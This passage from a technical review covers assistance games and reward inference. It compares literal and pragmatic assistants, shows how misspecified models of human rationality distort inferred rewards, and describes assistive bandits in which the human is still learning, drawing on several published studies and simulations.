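Milli and Dragan gave both sets of demonstrations to a literal and a pragmatic assistant, and each had to guess which of the eight reward sets was right. The pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal assistant did with people who were teaching, as the theorem predicts. The pragmatic assistant also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. The theory had predicted a gain there, and the assistant used a leading model of teaching that researchers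 had already tuned to human behaviour.

One explanation is that some participants who were supposed to teach didn't. The pedagogic model was a better description than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant should still have been more accurate than the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that real teachers also depart from the model in unidentified ways, and that the literal assistant is more robust to those departures.

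They then gave the pragmatic assistant a more accurate human model, a blend of literal and pedagogic behaviour. This model predicted people's moves much better, but the assistant's guesses about the rewards didn't improve. They show how this can happen with an example that has two goals and three actions. People with the first goal take action 1 or 2, and people with the second take action 2 or 3. Actions 1 and 3 each reveal the goal, however accurately the model predicts their frequency, so only action 2 is ambiguous. A model can therefore become a better predictor by getting the frequency of action 3 right, while becoming worse at interpreting action 2.

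### An assistant that the human cannot redirect

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that literal assistants have a more serious fault. Their example is the block-building game from the opening section, in which the human adds a block and then the assistant adds another, to make either a wide shape (both at the side) or an L (one at the side, one on top). The score now counts both blocks.

With a prior of 1/3 for the wide shape, as in the opening section, a block at the side can raise a literal assistant's probability only to 1/2, however reliable the human is. For any prior b, the limit is

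P(wide | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because a less reliable human would leave the probability lower. The ceiling appears whenever an action that is best for one goal is also among the best for another. If the true goal has prior probability b and k equally good actions, and the only alternative has m, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

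The assistant will place its own block at the side only if it considers the wide shape more likely than the L. But the ceiling on the wide shape's probability, 2b / (1 + b), is below ½ whenever b is below 1/3. With a prior of 0.2, for example, the ceiling is 1/3, so the assistant still considers the L twice as likely and finishes it by putting a block on top. A person who wants the wide shape would also get an L from a literal assistant if they put the first block on top, because the assistant would take this as proof of the L and add the missing block at the side.

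A pedagogic human can anticipate this problem. The next table gives the expected score of each opening move when b = 0.2, calculated from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulas. The human expects a literal assistant that sometimes makes mistakes (Boltzmann-rational with β = 1).

| | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Human wants the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Human wants the L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

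Someone who wants the L now has a reason to start on top, since this removes the assistant's doubts and makes a mistake less likely, while someone who wants the wide shape should start at the side. Because the two goals no longer share a best move, a pragmatic assistant that sees a side block becomes certain that the human wants the wide shape and completes it correctly, provided the human reliably picks the better move.

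The code depends on the assumption that R1 makes mistakes. If the pedagogic human expected a literal assistant that never made mistakes, both opening moves would end in an L and earn the same score, so the choice between them would convey nothing. With even a little noise, the same code emerges for every prior between 0 and 1, so people don't need to know what the assistant initially believes. Many other solutions of assistance games require that knowledge.

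Human teachers need to be reliable. When the human's β is 1, a side block raises the pragmatic assistant's probability for the wide shape from a prior of 20% to only 31%, about the same as for a literal assistant. The probability reaches 53% when β = 3 and 95% when β = 10.

### Which games one round can solve

In the block game, a single round of best responses, from R1 to H2 to R3, is enough to reach an optimal joint policy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this holds for a class of games they call action-separable, which meet two conditions. First, the pedagogic human's best actions for one goal must not overlap with those for any other. Second, signalling must not reduce the team's reward, so each of those actions could also be the first move of a team in which both players knew the goal.

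The proof relies on the human's first action, which reveals the goal without reducing the reward. The pair therefore earns as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start, and no pair of policies can earn more. Because both players receive the same reward, neither can gain by changing policy alone.

Checking whether a game belongs to this class, and finding the code if it does, takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, and requires no planning over beliefs. In calculations for the block game, the pragmatic assistant could become nearly certain of the wide shape even from a prior of 1%, while the literal assistant could reach only about 2% from the same prior.

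The class is narrow, though. Someone with four possible actions can't signal more than four goals in one step, which rules out games like the Minecraft one, where the number of possible houses is enormous. The paperclip game doesn't qualify either, because it has three human actions for a continuous range of goals and teaching slightly reduces the reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open what happens when one action is best for several goals and only partly narrows the possibilities. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) raises a related concern that Fisac and colleagues' earlier method isn't guaranteed to find a plan that distinguishes every hypothesis.

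### Comparing the two arguments in one game

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome, even when its human model is wrong. The block game can test both positions. Suppose the prior of 0.2 is accurate, so one person in five wants the wide shape, and that nobody makes mistakes. The chances of getting the right shape are then:

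| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human who wants the wide shape | 0% | 100% |
| Literal human who wants the L | 100% | 50% |
| Pedagogic human who wants the wide shape | 0% | 100% |
| Pedagogic human who wants the L | 100% | 100% |
| Average over literal humans | 80% | 60% |
| Average over pedagogic humans | 80% | 100% |

The averages follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the literal assistant gets its steady 80% by building an L for everyone. People who want the wide shape always get it from the pragmatic assistant, even if they aren't trying to teach, which supports Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. The pragmatic assistant does worse for literal humans who want the L, because half of them happen to start at the side and it treats this arbitrary choice as an instruction. A more responsive assistant gives people control only if they know how it will interpret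 their actions.

In this example, the pragmatic assistant has the higher average if more than half of people teach. This threshold depends heavily on the prior. For b below 1/3, it is (1 − 3b) / (1 − b), which is about 14% when b = 0.3 and 98% when b = 0.01. Above 1/3, the two assistants make the same moves. So even in this small game, neither assumption about the human is safer in general.

The block game also exaggerates the danger of the ceiling, because it ends right after the assistant's move. In a longer task, the human could give even a literal assistant more evidence by removing a wrong block.

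The kitchen simulations by Malik and colleagues are more favorable to the pragmatic assistant. Averaged over rational and error-prone versions of both players, humans who taught got the right dish 98% of the time with assistants that expected teaching and 87% with literal ones. For humans who didn't teach, the figures were 55% and 56%, so wrongly expecting teaching did almost no harm.

### What people would have to do

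It therefore matters how often people teach machines and whether they teach as the models predict. Experiments on communication between people suggest that those who hold the information often try to be helpful. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to place identical-looking keys in a room so that a stranger could work out which door each one opened. Their placements had a correlation of 0.95 with the predictions of a model of an informative designer, compared with 0.32 for a model of someone who only tried to save the stranger walking.

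People are less consistent when they interpret a message than when they send one. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) found that speakers in simple online games chose informative messages, but listeners rarely took advantage of this. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026) tested 254 people as listeners and found large differences in how deeply they reasoned. In an assistance game the human is mostly the sender, so the evidence about speakers matters more, and it is fairly encouraging for the pragmatic assistant.

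It comes from people communicating with other people, though, and they may treat a machine differently. Mayn and Demberg describe an earlier study of theirs in which participants knew the messages came from a simple computer program and interpreted them literally. A user who thinks an assistant is equally simple might not bother to send it subtle signals.

The most direct evidence is Malik and colleagues' pilot study, in which 12 people cooked with both a literal and a pragmatic virtual robot. The pragmatic robot did significantly better than the literal one when there were five possible recipes and about the same when there were fewer, and ten of the 12 participants preferred it. But the experimenters had told participants which robot expected to be taught, and ten participants had a technical background. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One described choosing ingredients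 "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible", which is what a pedagogic human does.

Alternatively, Milli and Dragan suggest keeping the assistant simple and making it easier to teach. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) found in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* that a robot's feedback changed how people demonstrated a movement to it. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), novices gave much better demonstrations while a computer scored them, but most of the improvement disappeared once the scoring stopped. A designer who relies on people to teach well may have to keep helping them.

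A better test would randomly assign ordinary users to a literal or a pragmatic assistant, without telling them which, and let the assistant act on what it inferred. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, participants never saw a learner respond, so they couldn't notice and correct a misunderstanding. The test should also report results separately for users whose goals the assistant initially thought unlikely. If Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are right, those users should do much better with the pragmatic assistant, whether or not they mean to teach. If Milli and Dragan are right, the pragmatic assistant should lose at least as much elsewhere, by treating choices people made for no particular reason as messages.

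## What the assistant must assume about human rationality

Literal and pragmatic assistants interpret actions differently, but both assume that people tend to choose what serves their goals and that their mistakes are random. Many real mistakes are systematic. For example, people put too much weight on the near future and overestimate their control over chance events. An assistant that doesn't allow for this will misread these errors as what the person wants, and watching the person for longer won't necessarily correct the misreading.

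### One behaviour, many explanations

Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| How the person chooses | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Choice | What they would like to be given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picks the highest value | 1 | 0 | tea | tea |
| picks the lowest value | −1 | 0 | tea | coffee |
| picks tea whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | tea | either |

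*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a "planner". A planner includes all of a person's rationality and biases. The first person in the table maximises a reward function R and the second minimises −R. Whatever has the highest R also has the lowest −R, so they would act identically in every situation, even though they want opposite things.

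The argument that follows from this has six steps:

1. A planner p and a reward function R together produce a policy, p(R) = π. To make the assistant's task as easy as possible, suppose it already knows π, meaning what the person would do in every situation. More observation then adds nothing.
2. Every reward function fits π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π anyway. So behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half of the largest regret possible.
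3. The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair (p, R) that the shortest computer program can generate. But "apply p to R" is a short instruction that turns any fitting pair into π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself.
4. Some useless pairs are almost that simple. One combines the planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives one point for whatever the person does and assumes that they greedily collect points, so someone who misreads a timetable must have wanted to miss the train. A third puts a minus sign in front of both halves of the second.
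5. The same two minus signs turn the sensible pair (p, R) into (−p, −R), which is about equally simple and has the opposite reward.
6. The sensible pair is probably more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include such details.

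The second step is a theorem. The next three hold in any programming language where operations such as negation are short to write. The last is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures. Even without the conjecture, the fifth step is a serious problem, because we can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

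People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as reasonable behaviour that nobody could have learned from observation alone. Some of these would be easy to give to an assistant. For instance, assuming that people usually pursue what they want is enough to rule out the explanation that the tea drinker longs for coffee. Specifying which of a person's habits are mistakes is much harder.

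### What each human model lets the assistant infer

The usual human models are normative assumptions of this kind. To compare them, suppose an assistant watches someone choose between an apple and a pear ten times and take the apple seven times.

| Human model | Assumption | What the assistant infers |
|---|---|---|
| optimal | the person always picks a best option | apples and pears are worth exactly the same |
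| ε-optimal | the person never picks anything worth more than ε less than the best option | the values differ by at most ε, and either could be higher |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | better options are more likely, and errors are random | apples are worth about 0.85 more |
| Boltzmann-rational with a known bias | as above, but whatever is at the front of the shelf seems one point better, and the apples are at the front | pears are worth about 0.15 more |

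The optimal model can explain mixed choices only by assuming that the person values the options equally, so a single mistaken choice removes all evidence of a preference. The ε-optimal model allows for mistakes, but it doesn't use how often each option is chosen, so it treats the seven apples and the three pears alike.

The Boltzmann model uses the frequencies. Its formula makes the ratio of the two probabilities equal to exp(β × the difference in value), so the best estimate of the difference is ln(7/3)/β, or about 0.85 when β = 1. If the designer sets β wrongly, the estimated difference will be too large or too small, but apples will still come out ahead. Assuming a known bias can improve or distort the estimate more, because subtracting one point for the position on the shelf reverses the conclusion. The reversal is correct only if the shelf really has that effect.

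### The cost of a wrong model

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors each model can tolerate. They suppose that the assistant has unlimited data and finds a reward function that explains the data under its own model of the human, but that the person's behavior differs from this model. The inferred reward function passes a weaker test if it has the same optimal policies as the true one, and a stronger test if it ranks all policies in the same order, which matters when the optimal policy isn't available.

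The optimal model fails both tests after any misspecification. The Boltzmann model passes the weaker test as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The shelf example does not meet this condition, because the person mostly takes apples while preferring pears. The Boltzmann model passes the stronger test only if the misspecification is a wrong value of β.

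Neither model passes even the weaker test if the designer is wrong about the discount factor γ or about how actions change the world. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one. The distance runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both reward functions rank policies the same way. Two years earlier, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward function.

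If the assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.91, for example, it can't tell from behaviour whether entering a certain room earns 910 points and leaving it one step later loses 1,000, because the discounted loss is also 910 and the two cancel. But if the person's true discount factor is 0.9, the discounted loss is only 900. The inferred reward function then makes visiting the room worth 10 points, which could outweigh everything the person actually cares about.

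Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed policy can have large effects under any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model. Under that model, a person who takes the apple 50.1% of the time prefers apples, and one who takes it 49.9% of the time prefers pears. Skalse and Abate's measure counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores how strong the preference is. Mistaking one preference for the other hardly matters if the person is almost indifferent, but it matters a great deal if they have a strong preference and choose unreliably. We can't tell which is true from the frequencies alone, because they depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value.

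Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too found a bad worst case: when actions are continuous, a human policy can be as close as one likes to the assumed model and still lead to a very large error in θ. However, the policy in their proof departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely to occur by chance. Under further conditions, they proved that

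expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model

where the error of the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

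Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The simulated players were shortsighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning to play. Ten real people also played, and they often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards a model of these people, the estimate of θ steadily improved, and small errors in the model never caused disastrous errors in the estimated reward.

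Skalse and Abate object that squared distance is a poor measure of error in a reward function. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not which actions are best, and a reward function with very small values is numerically close to its negative, which reverses every preference. They also object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting θ, which real problems rarely have.

Much of the disagreement comes from how many reward functions each side allows. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, θ was a single number, either the value of reaching a goal or the horizontal position of the landing pad, so the assistant could never infer a strange reward for entering a room. Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward function, and acknowledge that restricting the set might avoid some of their negative results. But a designer who restricts the set must be sure it contains what the person really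 wants, which is plausible for a landing pad and much less so for a general-purpose assistant.

### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

A perfectly rational person isn't always the easiest to understand. They take the apple every time whether it is slightly better or far better, while a Boltzmann-rational person's occasional pears show how large the difference is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, investigated how far this advantage extends. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state for a rational planner:

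V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here P is the probability of each next state s′, and r is the reward for the step. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann choice adds random errors. Distorting P produces optimism or an illusion of control, distorting r produces loss aversion, and lowering γ produces shortsightedness.

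In 20 small random decision problems, an assistant that knew the human's bias exactly and had enough data could learn more about the reward from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour. This was true of every type of bias except loss aversion, at some strength of the bias. A driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four sets of preferences. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four led to much the same manoeuvre, so the assistant learned almost nothing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a strong enough wish for speed made them leave the road to overtake, and the assistant gained about one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possibilities.

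The benefit can disappear if the assistant has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the assistant treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In many cases, though, an assistant that knew the type of bias did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was.

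All of these people were simulated because it is hard, throughout the field, to check whether an assistant has correctly inferred what a real person wants. A researcher needs another way to find out what that person wants, and any such method also depends on assumptions about the person's biases.

### Learning the biases

A designer can try to learn a person's biases instead of choosing them in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. To get around the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, they assumed either that the rewards in some tasks are known or that the person is close to noisily rational, so the network can start from noisy rationality and adjust. They also assumed that the same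 biases apply in every task. According to Chan and colleagues, the improvement over assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited, which Shah and colleagues attributed to the neural network planning less reliably than an exact algorithm.

The assistant in De Peuter and Kaski's *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2023) infers a person's biases while it is already helping them. It gives advice, and the person decides whether to take it. The model assumes that the person first thinks of an action, then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice between it and the suggested one, based on their own, possibly biased, estimate of each action's value. Each reaction to advice is therefore evidence about both the reward and the biases.

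One test was to plan a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half of the simulated users had an anchoring bias and refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If such a user turns down a distant museum, they may dislike museums or may just be resisting the detour. Their reaction to a nearby museum can help show which. From 18 interactions onwards, the advising assistant produced better trips than assistants that inferred the user's preferences and planned the trip themselves. It also did better than versions of itself that assumed every user had the bias, or that none did.

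In this approach the designer still has to supply the list of possible biases. The person's policy is fixed, and the model assumes that they lean towards whatever looks better to them, which rules out the minimiser. Advice has the further advantage that the person can ignore a bad suggestion, but this doesn't protect them if their biases lead them to accept it.

An assistant can also run experiments on the person. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, while the assistant sees only the choices. Such a user might notice every success but mistake half of all failures for successes, so that an option that succeeds 40% of the time seems to succeed 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose option actually succeeds 70% of the time will behave identically, so no analysis of the choices can distinguish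 the two users better than chance.

Confirmation bias, where people dismiss failures more readily the more confident they already are, is easier to detect. The assistant makes the user's favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives it up, while a biased user dismisses the failures and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to tell the two apart with an error rate of about 5%, or 27 rounds if the assistant couldn't dictate which option the user tried. But forced failures can reveal nothing about a bias that doesn't depend on the user's confidence. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would be intolerable in practice, and write that real systems should never fabricate outcomes.

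These experiments work because the designer assumes only two kinds of user, both of whom want the option to succeed. They don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's result that an assistant can't separate a person's planner from their reward, even if it is given the person's response to any intervention.

### Asking people what they want

An assistant could ask people what they want, and their answers can settle questions that actions leave open, such as whether the person who missed the train meant to. But answering is also behaviour, so the assistant needs a model of how people answer questions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Some people also don't yet know what they want.

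People's answers can also depend on what they think of the machine. In RLHF, raters often compare two short clips of behaviour. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a quick road along a cliff or a slower one inland. A rater who trusts the car will prefer the cliff road, and one who doesn't will prefer the inland road, even if both care equally about speed and safety. An assistant that ignores how much raters trust the car will mistake distrust for a dislike of speed.

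To test whether beliefs have this effect, they showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing. A third group saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster and a more cautious drive. After quality checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious drives significantly more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and the group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The experiment supports the claim that beliefs about a machine can shift preferences, but it doesn't show how much those beliefs distort ordinary ratings.

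Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the consequences in a grid world with cliffs. When the trained agent made no random moves, it scored 7.9 if the rater knew this and 3.5 if the rater expected half of its moves to be random. When half of its moves were random, it did better with a rater who expected this (−7.4) than with one who expected no random moves (−8.5). But when 10% of its moves were random, it scored highest with a rater who expected none, so accurate beliefs were not always best. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of what the current system does. This would make the raters' beliefs more accurate, but the designer would still have to model how those beliefs affect their answers.

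### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant could avoid the problem by not inferring a goal. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train an assistant to increase the human's empowerment, meaning how much the human's actions influence what happens next. One measure of this is how much information the human's actions carry about later states. If a person can try four doors and all of them are locked, their choice makes no difference and the measure is zero. If the doors lead to different rooms, the assistant can raise the measure to two bits by unlocking all four, without knowing which room the person wants.

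*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis et al., 2025) applies the idea to assistants that help people write code. Its assistant fills in the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make.

This approach doesn't require the assistant to separate a planner from a reward, and unlocking the doors helps people with opposite goals equally. But it assumes that people benefit from having more influence over outcomes and can use it well. Someone trying to quit gambling may want fewer options, and a person who misjudges risks could be worse off with the doors unlocked. The designer must also decide which outcomes count as different, since an assistant could otherwise increase the measure by adding choices nobody cares about. Empowerment alone also gives the assistant no reason to help a person get what they want when that means closing off other possibilities,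 as finishing a house does.

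## Humans who are still learning what they want

The biased humans in the previous section mostly knew what they wanted but were bad at choosing it. Often people don't know what they want, and have to try a food, a job or a piece of software before they can tell whether it suits them. An assistant may start watching them while they are still finding out.

Chan (2017), in *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example. Every day a person drinks either tea or coffee. One is worth 1 to them and the other 0, but at first neither the person nor their household robot knows which. If the person has to make the drink, that costs them 0.1. The robot could follow any of these policies:

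| Robot's policy | Expected daily reward from day 3 |
|---|---|
| wait to see what the person makes on day 1, then make that every day | 0.5 |
| never help | 0.9 |
| make either drink on day 1, let the person choose on day 2, then make that every day | 1 |

The first policy would be best for someone who knew their own taste. A person who doesn't know picks at random on day 1, so half the time the robot keeps serving them the wrong drink. In those cases, they learn after one cup that they would prefer the other drink, but the robot never gives them another chance to show it.

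### The assistive bandit

Chan and three co-authors developed this idea in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among N options. Each option gives a random reward with a fixed average that the player doesn't know. The player has to balance exploring (trying options to learn about them) against exploiting (picking the one that looks best).

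The assistive version splits the player in two. In each round:

1. The human suggests an option, based on which options the pair has tried and what they paid.
2. The assistant picks an option, which may be a different one, based on the human's suggestions and its own past picks.
3. The human sees what the assistant picked and receives the reward. The assistant never sees the reward.

The reward parameter θ now describes how each option pays, and neither player knows it. The pair's regret after T rounds is

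R(T) = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

where μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the option the assistant picked in round t. The benchmark is therefore a player who picks the best option every time.

An assistant that always follows the human's latest suggestion does exactly as well as the human would alone. To do better, it has to correct the human's learning without seeing the rewards the human is learning from.

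### Noise averages out, but a learner's errors can last

Helping is easy if the human knows which option is best and only makes random mistakes. The assistant can pick whatever the human has suggested most often. If the human suggests the best option with probability f* and each worse option i with probability fᵢ, the expected regret is at most

Σᵢ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

however long the game lasts. The assistant goes wrong only in rounds where a worse option has had at least as many suggestions as the best one. The probability of this shrinks exponentially, so the expected number of mistakes is finite. With two options and a human who is right 90% of the time, the total regret is at most 2.5 times the difference in value between the options. If the human is right only 60% of the time, the limit rises to about 50 times the difference. A lone bandit player can't achieve anything like this,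 because their regret must keep growing at least as fast as the logarithm of T.

Suppose the human is learning, and most often suggests the option with the best average so far. Such a person may never find the best option alone, because one unlucky experience can make them avoid it. Chan's team proved that an assistant can still make the pair consistent, meaning that the pair's average regret per round falls to zero. The assistant needs to make the human explore, but less and less often. For example, it could try the options in turn on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise pick the most frequent suggestion. It would then explore in 10% of the first 100 rounds but only 1% of the first 10,000. Since the human eventually tries every option many times, the human's averages approach the true values and the best option becomes the most frequent suggestion.

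Without the exploration, the same assistant can fail permanently. Suppose a familiar option always pays 0.5, and a new option pays either 1 or 0. The new option pays 1 with probability 0.8, so it is better on average, but the human only knows that this probability is between 0 and 1. The human is greedy and suggests whichever option looks best so far, or the new one if they tie. The assistant picks the option suggested most often, or the latest suggestion if there is a tie.

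1. In round 1 the human suggests the new option and the assistant picks it. One time in five, it pays nothing.
2. The human's estimate of the new option drops from 1/2 to 1/3, so they suggest the familiar one. Each option now has one suggestion, and the assistant follows the latest.
3. The familiar option pays 0.5 as usual, which tells the human nothing about the new one. They suggest the familiar option again, and it now leads by two suggestions to one.
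4. The human never learns anything more about the new option, so the pair loses an average of 0.3 per round for the rest of the game.

A greedy human would get stuck here on their own, and the assistant fails to help because it misinterprets their repeated suggestions. If it assumes that the human knows which option is better and suggests that option 90% of the time, then one suggestion of the new option and ten of the familiar one make the odds 9⁹ (nearly 400 million) to 1 that the familiar option is better. An assistant that knew the human was a greedy learner would infer only that the new option had failed once. That leaves a 25% chance that the new option is better, which justifies another try in a long game. A single success would raise the human's estimate back to 1/2, and they would start suggesting the new option again.

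Independent random mistakes cancel out as the assistant sees more suggestions. But a learner's suggestions all depend on the same experience, so ten of them may contain no more information than one. The assistant also decides what the human tries next, so it can prolong an error it hasn't noticed.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, describe the same vicious circle in recommender systems, where a user who misjudges an item rejects it and never finds out they would have liked it. They also designed a system that avoids this by offering two items at a time. It observes only which one the user takes and doesn't need to know the user's exact learning rule. Over T rounds, its regret grows roughly as T to the power ½ + γ, where γ is larger for users who learn more slowly or choose more erratically. When γ is close to 0, the average regret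 per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. When γ reaches ½, the average regret is no longer guaranteed to fall.

### A poor strategy that reveals every reward

"Win-stay, lose-shift" is a simple strategy for options that give a reward of either 1 or 0. After a 1, the human suggests the same option again. After a 0, they suggest one of the others at random. This works badly for someone playing alone. If one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 40%, they will choose the better one only 75% of the time, however long they play, because they abandon it after every failure.

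With the right assistant, however, this human does as well as an optimal learner. The assistant knows which option it picked last. If the human suggests that option again, the reward must have been 1, and if they suggest a different one, the reward must have been 0. The assistant can therefore infer all the rewards and apply the best bandit algorithm to them, treating each suggestion as a report on the last round rather than as a request. A human who suggested option 1 after every success and option 2 after every failure would be just as useful, even though their suggestions would not depend on which option they preferred.

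So a human who learns well alone isn't necessarily easier to help than one who learns badly. The paper calls this surprising, but in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan now calls it pretty obvious.

What matters is how much the suggestions reveal, and Chan's team found a minimum. Let j* be the best option, h₁ to hₜ the human's suggestions so far, and f(t) an upper limit on the probability that the assistant picks a wrong option in round t. Then

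I(j*; h₁, …, hₜ) ≥ (1 − f(t)) · log₂ N − 1

The left side is the mutual information between the best option and the suggestions, or how many bits the suggestions reveal about which option is best. With 1,024 options, the suggestions must reveal at least 8 bits for an assistant to be right 90% of the time. With four options, the minimum is 0.8 bits, so the bound is weak in small games. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how often anyone can guess correctly from incomplete information.

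The human can't reveal more than they have experienced. An assistant that always picks its current best guess may deprive them of the experience they need. The proof implies that the pair can't match an optimal learner without sampling every option often enough.

### Simulated learners and mistaken assistants

To test these results, Chan's team simulated games with four options and 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 or 0, with a chance of success drawn evenly from 0 to 1. They used five kinds of learner:

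- ε-greedy, which picks the option with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise
- win-stay, lose-shift
- Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the rewards so far
- upper credible limit (UCL), which favours options that are promising or uncertain and adds some randomness, and which researchers have used to model people
- the Gittins index, an optimal rule for an endless game in which later rewards count for less

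Each learner's assistant was a neural network trained using the simulated rewards. The assistant received only the learner's suggestions and its own past picks as input.

Assistants trained for the learner they were paired with helped every learner except the Gittins learner, which was already close to optimal. The win-stay, lose-shift learner gained the most. Its average regret fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while the best unassisted learner had a regret of 3.2. Chan's team attribute the remaining gap to imperfect training. Across 12 learners, including more and less random versions of the original ones, learners whose first five suggestions revealed more about the best option tended to have lower regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82).

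The team then gave each learner the assistants trained for the others. The table shows how much the assistant changed the total reward over 50 rounds. The last row and column are for a noisily optimal human, who knows the best option but picks at random 10% of the time.

| Actual human | Assistant expects ε-greedy | Expects win-stay, lose-shift | Expects Thompson | Expects UCL | Expects Gittins | Expects noisily optimal |
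|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.1 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Thompson | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| UCL | 1.8 | −1.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Gittins | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Noisily optimal | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −3.1 | 1.5 |

An assistant that treated learning as random error left four of the five learners worse off than they were without help. It harmed the ε-greedy learner most, who chooses at random exactly as often as the noisily optimal human and differs only in not knowing the best option at the start.

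Training the assistant for the wrong kind of learner was less harmful. Leaving out the Gittins learner, the assistant still helped in nine of the 16 pairings where it had been trained for a different kind of learner. The assistant trained for the ε-greedy learner helped all four learners that had room to improve, but no other assistant helped the ε-greedy learner. A designer who isn't sure how people learn might therefore do best with an assistant that works tolerably for several kinds of learner, though five simulated learners are a small sample on which to base that choice.

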